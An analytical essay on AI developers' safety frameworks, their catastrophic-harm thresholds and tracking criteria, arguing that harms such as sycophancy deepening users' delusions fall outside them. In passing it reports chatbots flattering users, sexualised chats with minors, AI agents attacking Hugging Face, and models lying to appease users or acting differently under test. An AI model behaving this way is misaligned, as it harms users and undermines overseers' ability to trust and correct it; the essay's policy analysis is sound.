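# Harms outside the catastrophic-risk categories of AI safety frameworks, and the mandate of safety teams

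## Safety frameworks and the other safety work inside an AI developer

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, and what protections it requires once a model reaches a set level of ability. Most of the large developers have published one. The frameworks cover much the same few risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Many of the harms seen so far fall outside these categories. Chatbots have flattered their users, held sexualised conversations with minors and written antisemitic posts, and people have harmed themselves after long exchanges with them. Developers handle such harms through other rules and other staff, and people disagree about whether this gives the harms enough weight.

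Suppose two employees of an AI developer are studying a model due for release next week. One, a biologist, has good evidence that the model helps people with little training make a dangerous pathogen. The other, a psychologist, has equally good evidence that the model deepens the delusions of users who are losing touch with reality, because it agrees with them and adds detail. OpenAI's published rules are fairly exact about what action the biologist can trigger, but they give several partial answers for the psychologist.

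### How a framework works

The biologist's finding falls under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was rewriting by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI first chooses which risk areas to cover, and calls them Tracked Categories. The three categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to be included, one of which is that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harm on that scale is usually called catastrophic, though companies and lawmakers set different thresholds.

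For each category, OpenAI then sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the risk rises meaningfully. In biology, a model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it gives someone with only basic technical training real help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. It reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without a human when connected to the right equipment.

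OpenAI then tests every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that it plans to release, but tests smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, together with the best supporting software they have, to find out how much it could help a determined attacker. If the automated scores are inconclusive, OpenAI can add laboratory studies, attacks on the model by human experts or an outside assessment.

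If the model has reached High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor usage to catch people who misuse it, or restrict access to people it trusts. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework, receives two written reports, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. It then recommends what to do, and company leadership decides.

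In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had been testing Astra, a forthcoming model, over the previous few days and had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that strengthening OpenAI's monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards had become more urgent because of the preliminary evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. In Astra's case, OpenAI acted on a test result about what the model might be able to do, without having to show that anyone had been harmed.

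The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this arrangement an "if-then" structure. The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, considers it particularly useful for dangers that have not yet appeared, since the company decides in advance which finding will trigger which response. Severity is only part of the reason the psychologist's finding fits this structure badly. Testers who remove a model's refusals and look for the most that an attacker could extract are measuring an ability, whereas the psychologist has found a tendency in how the model behaves in an ordinary conversation with a person who is not attacking anything.

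The research organisation METR proposed policies of this type in 2023, and the first appeared that September. By the end of the year Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which dealt with catastrophic risk from the outset. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025. From 2025 on, laws began to require what companies had been doing voluntarily. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).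 California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI responded to both sets of rules with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In an accompanying post, OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

It is less clear how firmly a published framework binds a company. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI point out that nobody yet knows what will count as a violation. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young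 field, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. But they found so many phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" that they think the frameworks are more useful to companies for improving their own risk management than to outsiders for holding companies to account.

### The rest of the safety work

In a footnote, OpenAI says that its wider "safety stack" deals with many harms below its framework's severity bar, and that it set the bar high so that the most serious risks get attention in proportion to their size. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that many developers already have broad risk policies, and that a framework adds scrutiny for the few dangers that ordinary risk management may not contain. These are developers' accounts of themselves, but the other layers of safety work do exist, and the psychologist could take her evidence to several of them.

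The closest fit is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. One rule applies directly to the psychologist's case. Users may ask for answers from a particular point of view, but, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model should not infer such a wish merely from what it thinks the person would like to hear. Doing so is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Anthropic calls its counterpart to the Spec a constitution.

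So the psychologist can point to a published rule and show that the model breaks it. It is uncertain how much this will help her, because OpenAI presents the Spec as an aim and, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, concedes that its current models do not fully meet it. The company therefore already expects some departures. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the changes from the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also finds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases, and a user who sincerely asks for support in a false belief may well be one.

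Usage policies set out what users and business customers may not do with a model. OpenAI, for example, restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Trust and safety staff write and enforce these rules, and review conduct that users report or software flags. They can close an account or uncover a covert influence campaign. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it assigned the risk to these measures and to the Model Spec. Usage policies and their enforcement are better suited to dealing with propagandists than to helping people in distress, because someone with a delusion has broken no rule, and a ban would punish the person the psychologist wants to protect. Trust and safety work also includes protective measures. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a community safety report with new protections for teenagers, dated 30 October 2026.

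Developers also run ordinary safety tests, which check whether a model refuses the requests that company policy requires it to refuse. OpenAI does this with questions about building nuclear weapons, a risk that it studies but does not track. These tests examine the behaviour that users will see, including refusals, so the psychologist could in principle design one around conversations with deluded users. Its value would depend on whether the company made it launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result stops the release until the problem is resolved.

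Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers intend. They look for signs of misalignment, such as deception or unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted in November 2026, places alignment tests at the stage when staff begin to use a model inside the company. Sycophancy arguably belongs under alignment too, since developers did not intend it, but the best-known current work emphasises other problems. Also in November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce's assignment is the closest to the psychologist's concern, because it will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests.

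Some of the results reach the public in a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, describes the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in cybersecurity. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to publishing, for major releases, its test results in each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing the model. The framework contains no matching commitment for other harms, although a system card may well cover them.

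The psychologist has one more route if the model is already in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines a broad response plan for AI safety incidents, which staff, users, regulators and journalists can report. Response teams then judge the severity, look for the cause and work on a lasting fix. The outline doesn't name any finding that would by itself hold back the next release.

These parts overlap. The safeguards that OpenAI can require for a dangerous biological model include usage monitoring, human investigators and account bans, which are all trust-and-safety work. OpenAI also counts alignment among the possible protections against a model that causes severe harm on its own. The biologist's advantage is partly that someone is responsible for her problem. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company has research leaders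 for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety. These areas are the three Tracked Categories. The spokesperson was answering a question about the Preparedness team, so the statement doesn't show who at OpenAI, if anyone, is responsible for the psychologist's problem.

### Three claims about the difference

The difference between the biologist's position and the psychologist's can support three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

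**Developers acknowledge that their frameworks leave out certain harms.** The omissions vary. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation, NVIDIA covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere covers child sexual exploitation. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, but defines it mainly through influence operations and election interference, and calls its approach exploratory. Harms missing from a developer's first list may also be hard to add later, since Stelling and colleagues gave most companies close to zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. The disagreement is about whether developers have good reasons for their omissions.

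Leaving a harm out of a framework does not show that staff have less standing on it, meaning less recognised power to have a problem examined, escalated and, if necessary, made a reason to stop a release. A company could block a launch over a failed sycophancy test even if its framework doesn't mention sycophancy. The biologist's power is also limited, because the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The question can be settled only by actual cases that show who gave a warning, who heard it, and whether the release went ahead.

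A safety team's mandate is the set of problems it has the assignment, staff and authority to work on. To establish that the frameworks themselves caused these mandates to shrink, one would have to show that a team used to work on harms outside the framework, that it stopped, and that the framework was the reason. A budget cut, a reorganisation or commercial pressure could have had the same effect. Reorganisations can also affect staff who work on catastrophic risk. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams, but OpenAI told Constantin that it had not disbanded the team. Even if the report is right, the team assessed catastrophic risks, so its breakup is not evidence that its work had crowded out anyone else's.

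## How much harm counts as catastrophic

If the psychologist asked OpenAI to add her problem to the Preparedness Framework, she would have to show, among other things, that the harm could be large enough. It is hard to tell in advance whether she could, because developers set very different thresholds and seldom explain whether many small harms can be added together.

### The levels in the current texts

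OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its newer Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet the rules of California and the EU, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is about 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for economic losses, although it also counts grave injuries. A cyberattack that killed 60 hospital patients would meet the newer threshold but fall far short of the older one. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because it wants the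 Preparedness Framework to advance the science and follow the company's changing practice.

Anthropic defines catastrophic risk mostly in words rather than numbers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses the term for the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, including threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company intends the term's plain meaning and addresses legal thresholds, such as California's, in separate documents. The one it has published for California covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

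Anthropic's policy comes closest to quantifying catastrophic harm when it compares new kinds of chemical and biological weapons with COVID-19. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required potential damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and by July the weapon needed only the potential for consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic also changed what the model must be able to do. In April, a model met the requirement if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Now it must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The policy now requires less severe harm, but its ability requirement is more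 specific and arguably higher, so the amount of harm alone does not show how strict a framework is.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two grades of harm, "severe" and "significant". Its main thresholds are for severe harm, and in April 2026 the company added lower thresholds for significant risks that may appear in less capable models. A model now reaches one of these if it could help people carry out a chemical or biological attack with significant but not severe consequences.

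In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a change it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta considers an outcome catastrophic only if it has "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". The framework's cybersecurity outcomes refer to large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

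| Document | How much harm | One event or a total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | The definition has no single-incident clause |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses | A single incident |
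| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Existential threats or destabilised global systems; for new weapons, consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | The definition has no single-incident clause |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | "Severe" harm, with a lower grade for "significant" harm | Misuse thresholds refer to additional expected harm |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Gradual harm may fall outside; losses from mass scams count |

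Lawmakers have also changed their thresholds. An analysis for the California State Assembly put the threshold in an early draft of SB 53 at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's wording suggests that the death threshold later fell to 50. In other respects the bill became narrower. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits and raising the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also merged a separate definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk.

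### What the numbers leave at zero

These levels apply to harm that could happen, not harm that already has. OpenAI asks whether a capability could plausibly cause harm on the required scale, so a pathogen that nobody has made can meet the threshold. A chatbot that has gravely injured 500 people does not meet it on that record alone, because the threshold is thousands. Anyone who wants to count it would have to argue that the same defect could plausibly injure several times as many.

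The figures are also rough. OpenAI lists deaths and dollars as alternatives, which implies an exchange rate between them. On the lowest reading of the Preparedness Framework, the threshold is 2,000 people or $200 billion, which works out to $100 million per person. The Frontier Governance Framework's 50 deaths or $1 billion works out to $20 million per death. OpenAI doesn't present either figure as the value of a life, and both pairs look more like round numbers for "very large" than the result of a calculation.

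Much of what worries the psychologist can't be measured in deaths or dollars. A user might become convinced, over weeks of agreeable conversation, that the chatbot is a spirit with a mission for him, and leave his family. He hasn't died, and he may not have lost any money. OpenAI's definition does not settle whether a psychotic episode is a grave injury. A sexualised conversation with a child, or an antisemitic post, usually counts as zero on both measures, however bad it is. Adding up such harms across users still gives zero, which limits what the psychologist could gain from a rule that let her do so.

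### One event or many

For harms that do count, a single-incident clause can matter more than the size of the threshold. Under such a clause, the largest incident must meet the threshold by itself, whereas a cumulative rule uses the total across incidents. If the threshold is 50 deaths, an attack that kills 60 people at once exceeds it. But if 6,000 people die separately, each after a conversation with the same model, the largest incident is one death. Likewise, a fraud that takes $100 from each of 20 million people costs them $2 billion in total, but if each theft is a separate incident, the largest loss is $100.

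OpenAI's wording is open to interpretation. The phrase about a single incident might apply to both deaths and money, or only to the money. OpenAI also introduces the figures with the word "including", so they may be examples of severe harm rather than the limits of the category. It also isn't obvious what counts as an incident. If a company releases a faulty update to all its users at once, a lawyer could call the release a single incident with many victims, like a contaminated batch of medicine that poisons people in different towns. But it is at least as natural to treat each conversation as a separate incident, particularly if the users were harmed months apart and for partly different reasons.

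The Preparedness Framework's definition has no such clause, so thousands of separate deaths could in principle be severe enough. They would still have to meet OpenAI's other criteria, one of which is that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta applies almost the same criterion and acknowledges that its framework therefore excludes some "catastrophic harms", which may unfold gradually or be partly remediable. It calls these harms serious but leaves them to other safety processes. A model that caused only gradual harm could fall in Meta's lowest risk band, where the listed measure is "Deploy", although Meta says final decisions may take other factors into account.

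Yet Meta does add up losses over many victims in one case. Its catastrophic outcomes include large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through fraud, extortion and scams. The scenario includes long confidence tricks in which criminals gradually win their victims' trust, and the example capabilities include an AI that runs tens of thousands of realistic accounts to target people around the world. The victims would lose their savings separately, perhaps over months, and nobody would experience this as one disaster. So a framework can sum harm across people. The obstacle for the psychologist is that her case, unlike Meta's scams, has no criminal who intends the harm and uses the model as a tool.

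Google DeepMind's wording differs but leads to a similar result. Its misuse thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm usually means the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added together. By that measure, a 1% chance of 200,000 deaths is equal to 2,000 separate deaths that are certain to happen. Google DeepMind also has an exploratory threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations as they interact, which sounds close to what the psychologist has found. But the threshold belongs to the misuse category, which the company defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm, and there is no threat actor when a model deepens a delusion simply because it is agreeable.

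### A worked example

A harm can be very small for the average user and still reach these levels in total. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has one billion weekly users, and one in 1,000 of them, or one million people, shows signs of a serious mental health crisis in a given week. If the chatbot gravely injured 2,000 of those people, the low end of OpenAI's "thousands", that would be one in 500 of the people in crisis and two in a million of all users.

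If the threshold is more than 50 deaths and separate deaths can be added together, 51 deaths would count as catastrophic, or about one in 20,000 of the users in crisis. Financial losses would add up even faster. If the chatbot's mistakes cost every user one dollar, the total would be $1 billion.

Nobody knows what share of vulnerable users real chatbots harm. An estimate of how many users show signs of crisis doesn't measure this, because most of them might have been in crisis anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them. A weekly estimate also doesn't show how many different people are involved over a year. The arithmetic shows only that a harm could be very rare among users and still reach a catastrophic total.

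Another question is whether to subtract the people the chatbot helped. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so Anthropic does weigh the two in some form. Suppose the invented chatbot gravely injures 2,000 people and saves 3,000 others from injury. It has done good on balance, and withdrawing it would leave more people injured. But if a less flattering version would have saved the same 3,000 and injured only 200, the company is responsible for 1,800 injuries it could have avoided. The psychologist objects to avoidable injuries like these, and she is not proposing that the company have no chatbot.

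To find the difference, the company could give the two versions to two randomly chosen groups and count the injuries. Developers already release models to a limited percentage of users first, and Meta's framework covers such releases, including comparisons of this kind. But the groups would have to be very large. Suppose that 100 in every million users would suffer the injury with either version, and that the flattering version raises this to 102. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 400 million people in each group, and the two groups together would include most of its users. If it could identify the people in crisis, and all the injuries occurred among them, about 360,000 in each group would be enough. That is still an enormous trial, and few people would think it ethical to run one with a version that the company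 suspected of harming people in crisis.

Two thousand deaths in one attack would be on the news within hours, but the same number spread over a billion users could be almost impossible to detect in the company's data. Before release, a psychologist can more easily show that the model encourages delusions in test conversations than predict how many people it will injure. The test results are evidence of a dangerous tendency, but one can't directly calculate a number of injuries from them.

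### Harms that build on one another

In the example, each injury happens to one person, and the total is a simple sum. Some harms also build on one another. Suppose a popular chatbot leans slightly towards one candidate in a close election. No user is injured, and a reviewer reading any single conversation may find nothing alarming, but together the small shifts could change who governs. This is an accumulative risk, meaning that many small effects could combine over time into serious damage without any one event that people would recognise as the catastrophe. Adding up each user's loss would miss this damage, because it is to something the users share.

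Anthropic's definition could in principle cover this, since a company could destabilise "global systems" slowly. But the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and the automation of research. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes closer with its category of harmful manipulation, though so far OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three categories. OpenAI also believes that monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing beforehand. That may well be right for a coordinated campaign, which investigators can trace to a group of accounts, but it is less reassuring for a small effect across everyone's conversations.

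Developers are more willing to accept a long and uncertain path to harm when the danger is loss of control. Meta treats losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before release, or to monitor it in use, as a catastrophic outcome in itself, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. It does not try to list the catastrophes that loss of control could cause, because many of them, and their timing, may be unforeseeable. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage also depends on whether an AI system could substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, so neither company has to estimate a number of deaths first.

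A developer could reason about accumulative harm in the same way. For instance, it could decide that it must always be able to notice when a model is making its users worse, and treat losing that ability as serious even if no one has died. The comparison is imperfect, because Meta defines loss of control as a situation that people cannot feasibly reverse, whereas a company can usually change or withdraw a chatbot that flatters people.

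### Reasons for a high bar

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that harms get attention in proportion to their magnitude. That supports giving a possible pandemic far more attention than an occasional bad answer, and few people would disagree. At the top of its scale, OpenAI warns that a model able to help create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could contribute to millions of deaths. But 2,000 deaths in one event are the same magnitude of harm as 2,000 separate deaths, so a developer that treats them differently needs a reason other than proportion.

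One objection to counting cumulative harm is that the total depends heavily on a product's popularity. If two chatbots harm the same tiny share of their users, and one has ten thousand users while the other has a billion, only the second will reach a catastrophic total. Another objection is that, without a time limit, ten deaths a year would add up to 2,000 after two centuries. These are good objections to a crude rule, but they are weaker against one that sets a period, such as a year, and compares the product with a safer version of itself. It may also be reasonable to ask more of the company with a billion users, because the same defect hurts more people there.

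If a framework that can stop a launch also had to cover every harm a chatbot might do, staff would spend less time on each harm and might come to treat the framework's warnings as routine. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, saying that it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The argument is more persuasive if those other processes can also stop a launch when needed.

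The best argument for the distinction is that a company can correct gradual harm. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, so the precautions have to come first. When a chatbot harms people one at a time, its developer has a chance to learn from the early cases and change the model before the total grows. But the company has to notice those cases, and judging by the worked example, they may not show up in its statistics. It will depend on complaints, research into individual conversations, and staff like the psychologist whose warnings lead to action. If these fail, gradual harm can continue for as long as people use the model.

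A framework can also set different requirements for different levels of severity, instead of excluding every harm below a single threshold. Google DeepMind uses two grades. At the lower grade, it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and someone with authority must find that risk acceptable before an external release. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, but only at the higher grade. So far the company has set lower thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might evade human oversight. It has none for a model that harms its users by agreeing with them, though it says it may add other thresholds.

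## Which risks qualify for tracking

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is severity. The other four concern how the harm comes about and whether anyone can test for it beforehand. So the psychologist could convince OpenAI that her problem is severe enough, and it still might not be tracked.

### The five criteria

OpenAI introduced the criteria in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, and a footnote credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as a partial influence. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company explains that the criteria pick out the risks it most needs to prepare for in advance. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that is all of the following:

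1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches OpenAI's threshold of deaths, grave injuries or economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. "The same outcome" includes its scale, its cost and the kind of person who causes it.
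5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The risk the biologist found qualifies for tracking fairly easily. A beginner who could not have made the pathogen in 2021 might now do so with the model's help, testers can check how good that help is, and an outbreak could kill thousands before anyone contained it.

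A risk must meet all five criteria, so borderline cases tend to fail. If a risk had an 80% chance of satisfying reviewers on each criterion, and the five judgements were independent, it would have a 33% chance of satisfying them on all five.

Which risks qualify therefore depends heavily on how strictly OpenAI reads the criteria, and it reads some of them generously for the risks it tracks. Hackers were attacking companies long before 2021, yet a model can reach the High threshold in cybersecurity by automating familiar kinds of attack and multiplying their number. Such attacks are net new only in scale and cost. OpenAI calls AI self-improvement "potentially irremediable" but concedes that its consequences are hard to predict. But it doesn't track nuclear weapons, partly because it cannot fully study their development outside a classified setting, so a harm's absence from the list does not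 mean that OpenAI considers it small.

### Four harms against the criteria

OpenAI has publicly applied the criteria to persuasion and concluded that it doesn't meet them, without saying which one it fails. The framework includes no such judgment on sycophancy, emotional dependence or sexualised chat with minors. The judgments below are based on the definitions, and many are open to dispute.

| Criterion | Political persuasion | Sycophancy | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Sexualised chat with minors |
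|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Arguable: the path from changed opinions to mass deaths or huge losses is long, though incitement to violence would shorten it | Yes, if injuries add up: users act on delusions or dangerous plans that the model endorsed | Yes, if injuries add up: users withdraw from other people and come to harm | Arguable: lasting trauma is plausible, but thousands of grave injuries are harder to establish |
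| Measurable | Partly: researchers can measure changes of opinion, but not easily their effect on an election | Arguable: testers can count flattering replies, but these show a tendency, not a capability | Doubtful: dependence may take months to develop | Arguable: testers can pose as children, but they too would be measuring a tendency |
| Severe | Arguable: a manipulated election has no obvious toll in deaths or dollars | Only if separate injuries add up | Only if separate injuries add up | Probably not, unless psychological trauma counts as grave injury |
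| Net new | Arguable: propaganda is old, but a cheap personal conversation with every voter is not | Arguable: flatterers are old, but none could talk to a billion people | Arguable: companion chatbots existed in 2021, but they were much less convincing | Doubtful: adults groomed children online before 2021, though a chatbot could do it on a larger scale |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably not: opinions shift gradually and opponents can reply, except just before a vote | Arguable: a death is final, but the developer can change the model before many more follow | Probably not: it grows slowly, and people can recover | Arguably yes: the conversation itself harms the child |

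The fifth criterion is the hardest for persuasion and emotional dependence to meet. Sycophancy also has difficulty meeting the second, because almost any chatbot can flatter and the concern is how often it does. Sexualised chat with minors arguably meets the fifth criterion but probably not the severity criterion, however wrong it is.

Whether sycophancy qualifies depends on what counts as the outcome. Suppose a model's flattery contributes to one user's death. That outcome is irremediable, so it meets the fifth criterion, but one death is far too few to meet the third, which requires severity. If the psychologist treats 2,000 such deaths as a single outcome, it becomes severe. OpenAI could then reply that it would have restored an earlier version of the model after the first few deaths, so the others were never inevitable. She can therefore meet both criteria only by defining the outcome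 differently for each.

She has a reasonable answer, because the definition requires only that no feasible remedy exists. If lawsuits reveal the pattern two years later, the company could have prevented most of the deaths in theory but not in practice. Emotional dependence is even harder to undo, since taking away a chatbot that someone relies on may hurt that person.

On this reading, any slow harm becomes irremediable if nobody looks for it, so whether a harm qualifies for tracking would depend on how well OpenAI monitors its products. One could object to that dependence, but it seems sensible. If the company could show that it would detect such deaths early, it would have a much better case for leaving sycophancy off the list.

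### How OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a risk category. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, it planned to rate the risk in each tracked category before and after safeguards. By the time OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Medium was one level below High, and OpenAI abolished the low and medium levels in the same revision, explaining that they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. So dropping persuasion probably didn't lift any restriction then in force. It did end a regular measurement, and with it the possibility that a more persuasive model would one day reach High and need safeguards before release.

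OpenAI explains the decision by saying that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society and that the risks don't fit its criteria. Besides its own rules and investigations, it cites its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops technical standards for recording where media came from, and its work in support of state bills on the subject in Florida and California. Records of where media came from can help people recognise a faked video, but they are much less useful against a chatbot that changes someone's mind in conversation, since the user already knows that he is talking to an AI.

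OpenAI also says that it continues to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. The framework mentions emotional well-being only here, in the explanation of what OpenAI will handle elsewhere. OpenAI left persuasion off its research categories as well, a second list for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings on capabilities in that list.

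Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, under the heading "Persuaded to Not Worry About It", that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. He did acknowledge that other developers do some of the things for which he criticises OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change for *Fortune* in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, whose headline said that OpenAI no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The headline goes further than OpenAI's own explanation, because a company can think a risk important and still manage it outside its framework. But the other measures have no equivalent of the High threshold, so they set no level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must add safeguards or hold back a model.

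OpenAI published the criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, so an outsider can't tell whether they led to the removal or justified a decision the company had already made. OpenAI also didn't explain why cybersecurity meets the criteria but persuasion doesn't. If a model that multiplies familiar cyberattacks creates a net new risk, then a model that multiplies familiar propaganda arguably does too.

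OpenAI has a better defence under the fifth criterion. A cyberattack can shut down hospitals within minutes, whereas a propaganda campaign usually needs weeks, during which journalists and opponents can answer it and OpenAI can close the accounts behind it. Persuasive skill is also difficult to restrict, because a campaign for vaccination and a campaign of lies use much the same abilities. These are reasons to doubt that a capability threshold would work well for persuasion, but weaker reasons to stop measuring it, since the company's investigators could still learn what to expect from a rising score. Even in the Frontier Governance Framework, which includes manipulation, OpenAI has so far described levels of risk only for the other three categories.

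### Abilities and tendencies

Even if OpenAI decided to track sycophancy, its current tests would probably miss the problem, because they measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do.

Two versions of a chatbot could get the same score on a test of ability even if one were 20 times as likely to feed a user's delusion. For example, when a user claims that his neighbours are sending him coded messages, the first version might agree with him in 2% of test conversations and the second in 40%. A test of ability would ask each version outright to write a reply that agrees with him, and both would do so every time.

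Testing ability makes sense for weapons. A terrorist will keep rewording his request until he gets past the model's refusals, so the model's usual behaviour gives little protection. OpenAI treats even the results of tests run without refusals as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a way to get more out of it. Abilities are also easier to measure than tendencies, which may vary with the wording of a question or the length of a conversation, and a model might behave better when it recognises a test. But in the case of the man with the neighbours, the danger comes entirely from the chatbot's usual behaviour.

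OpenAI does consider tendencies at one point in the framework. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the company requires safeguards against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale. It lists "lying to the user to appease them", which is very close to sycophancy, among the signs of misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that only cybersecurity triggers these safeguards. A model below High in cybersecurity could therefore flatter its users without OpenAI having to apply them. A sycophantic model that reaches High might also pass, because OpenAI accepts five kinds of evidence and doesn't require all of them. For instance, the company could show that its monitoring would catch the model before it did severe harm.

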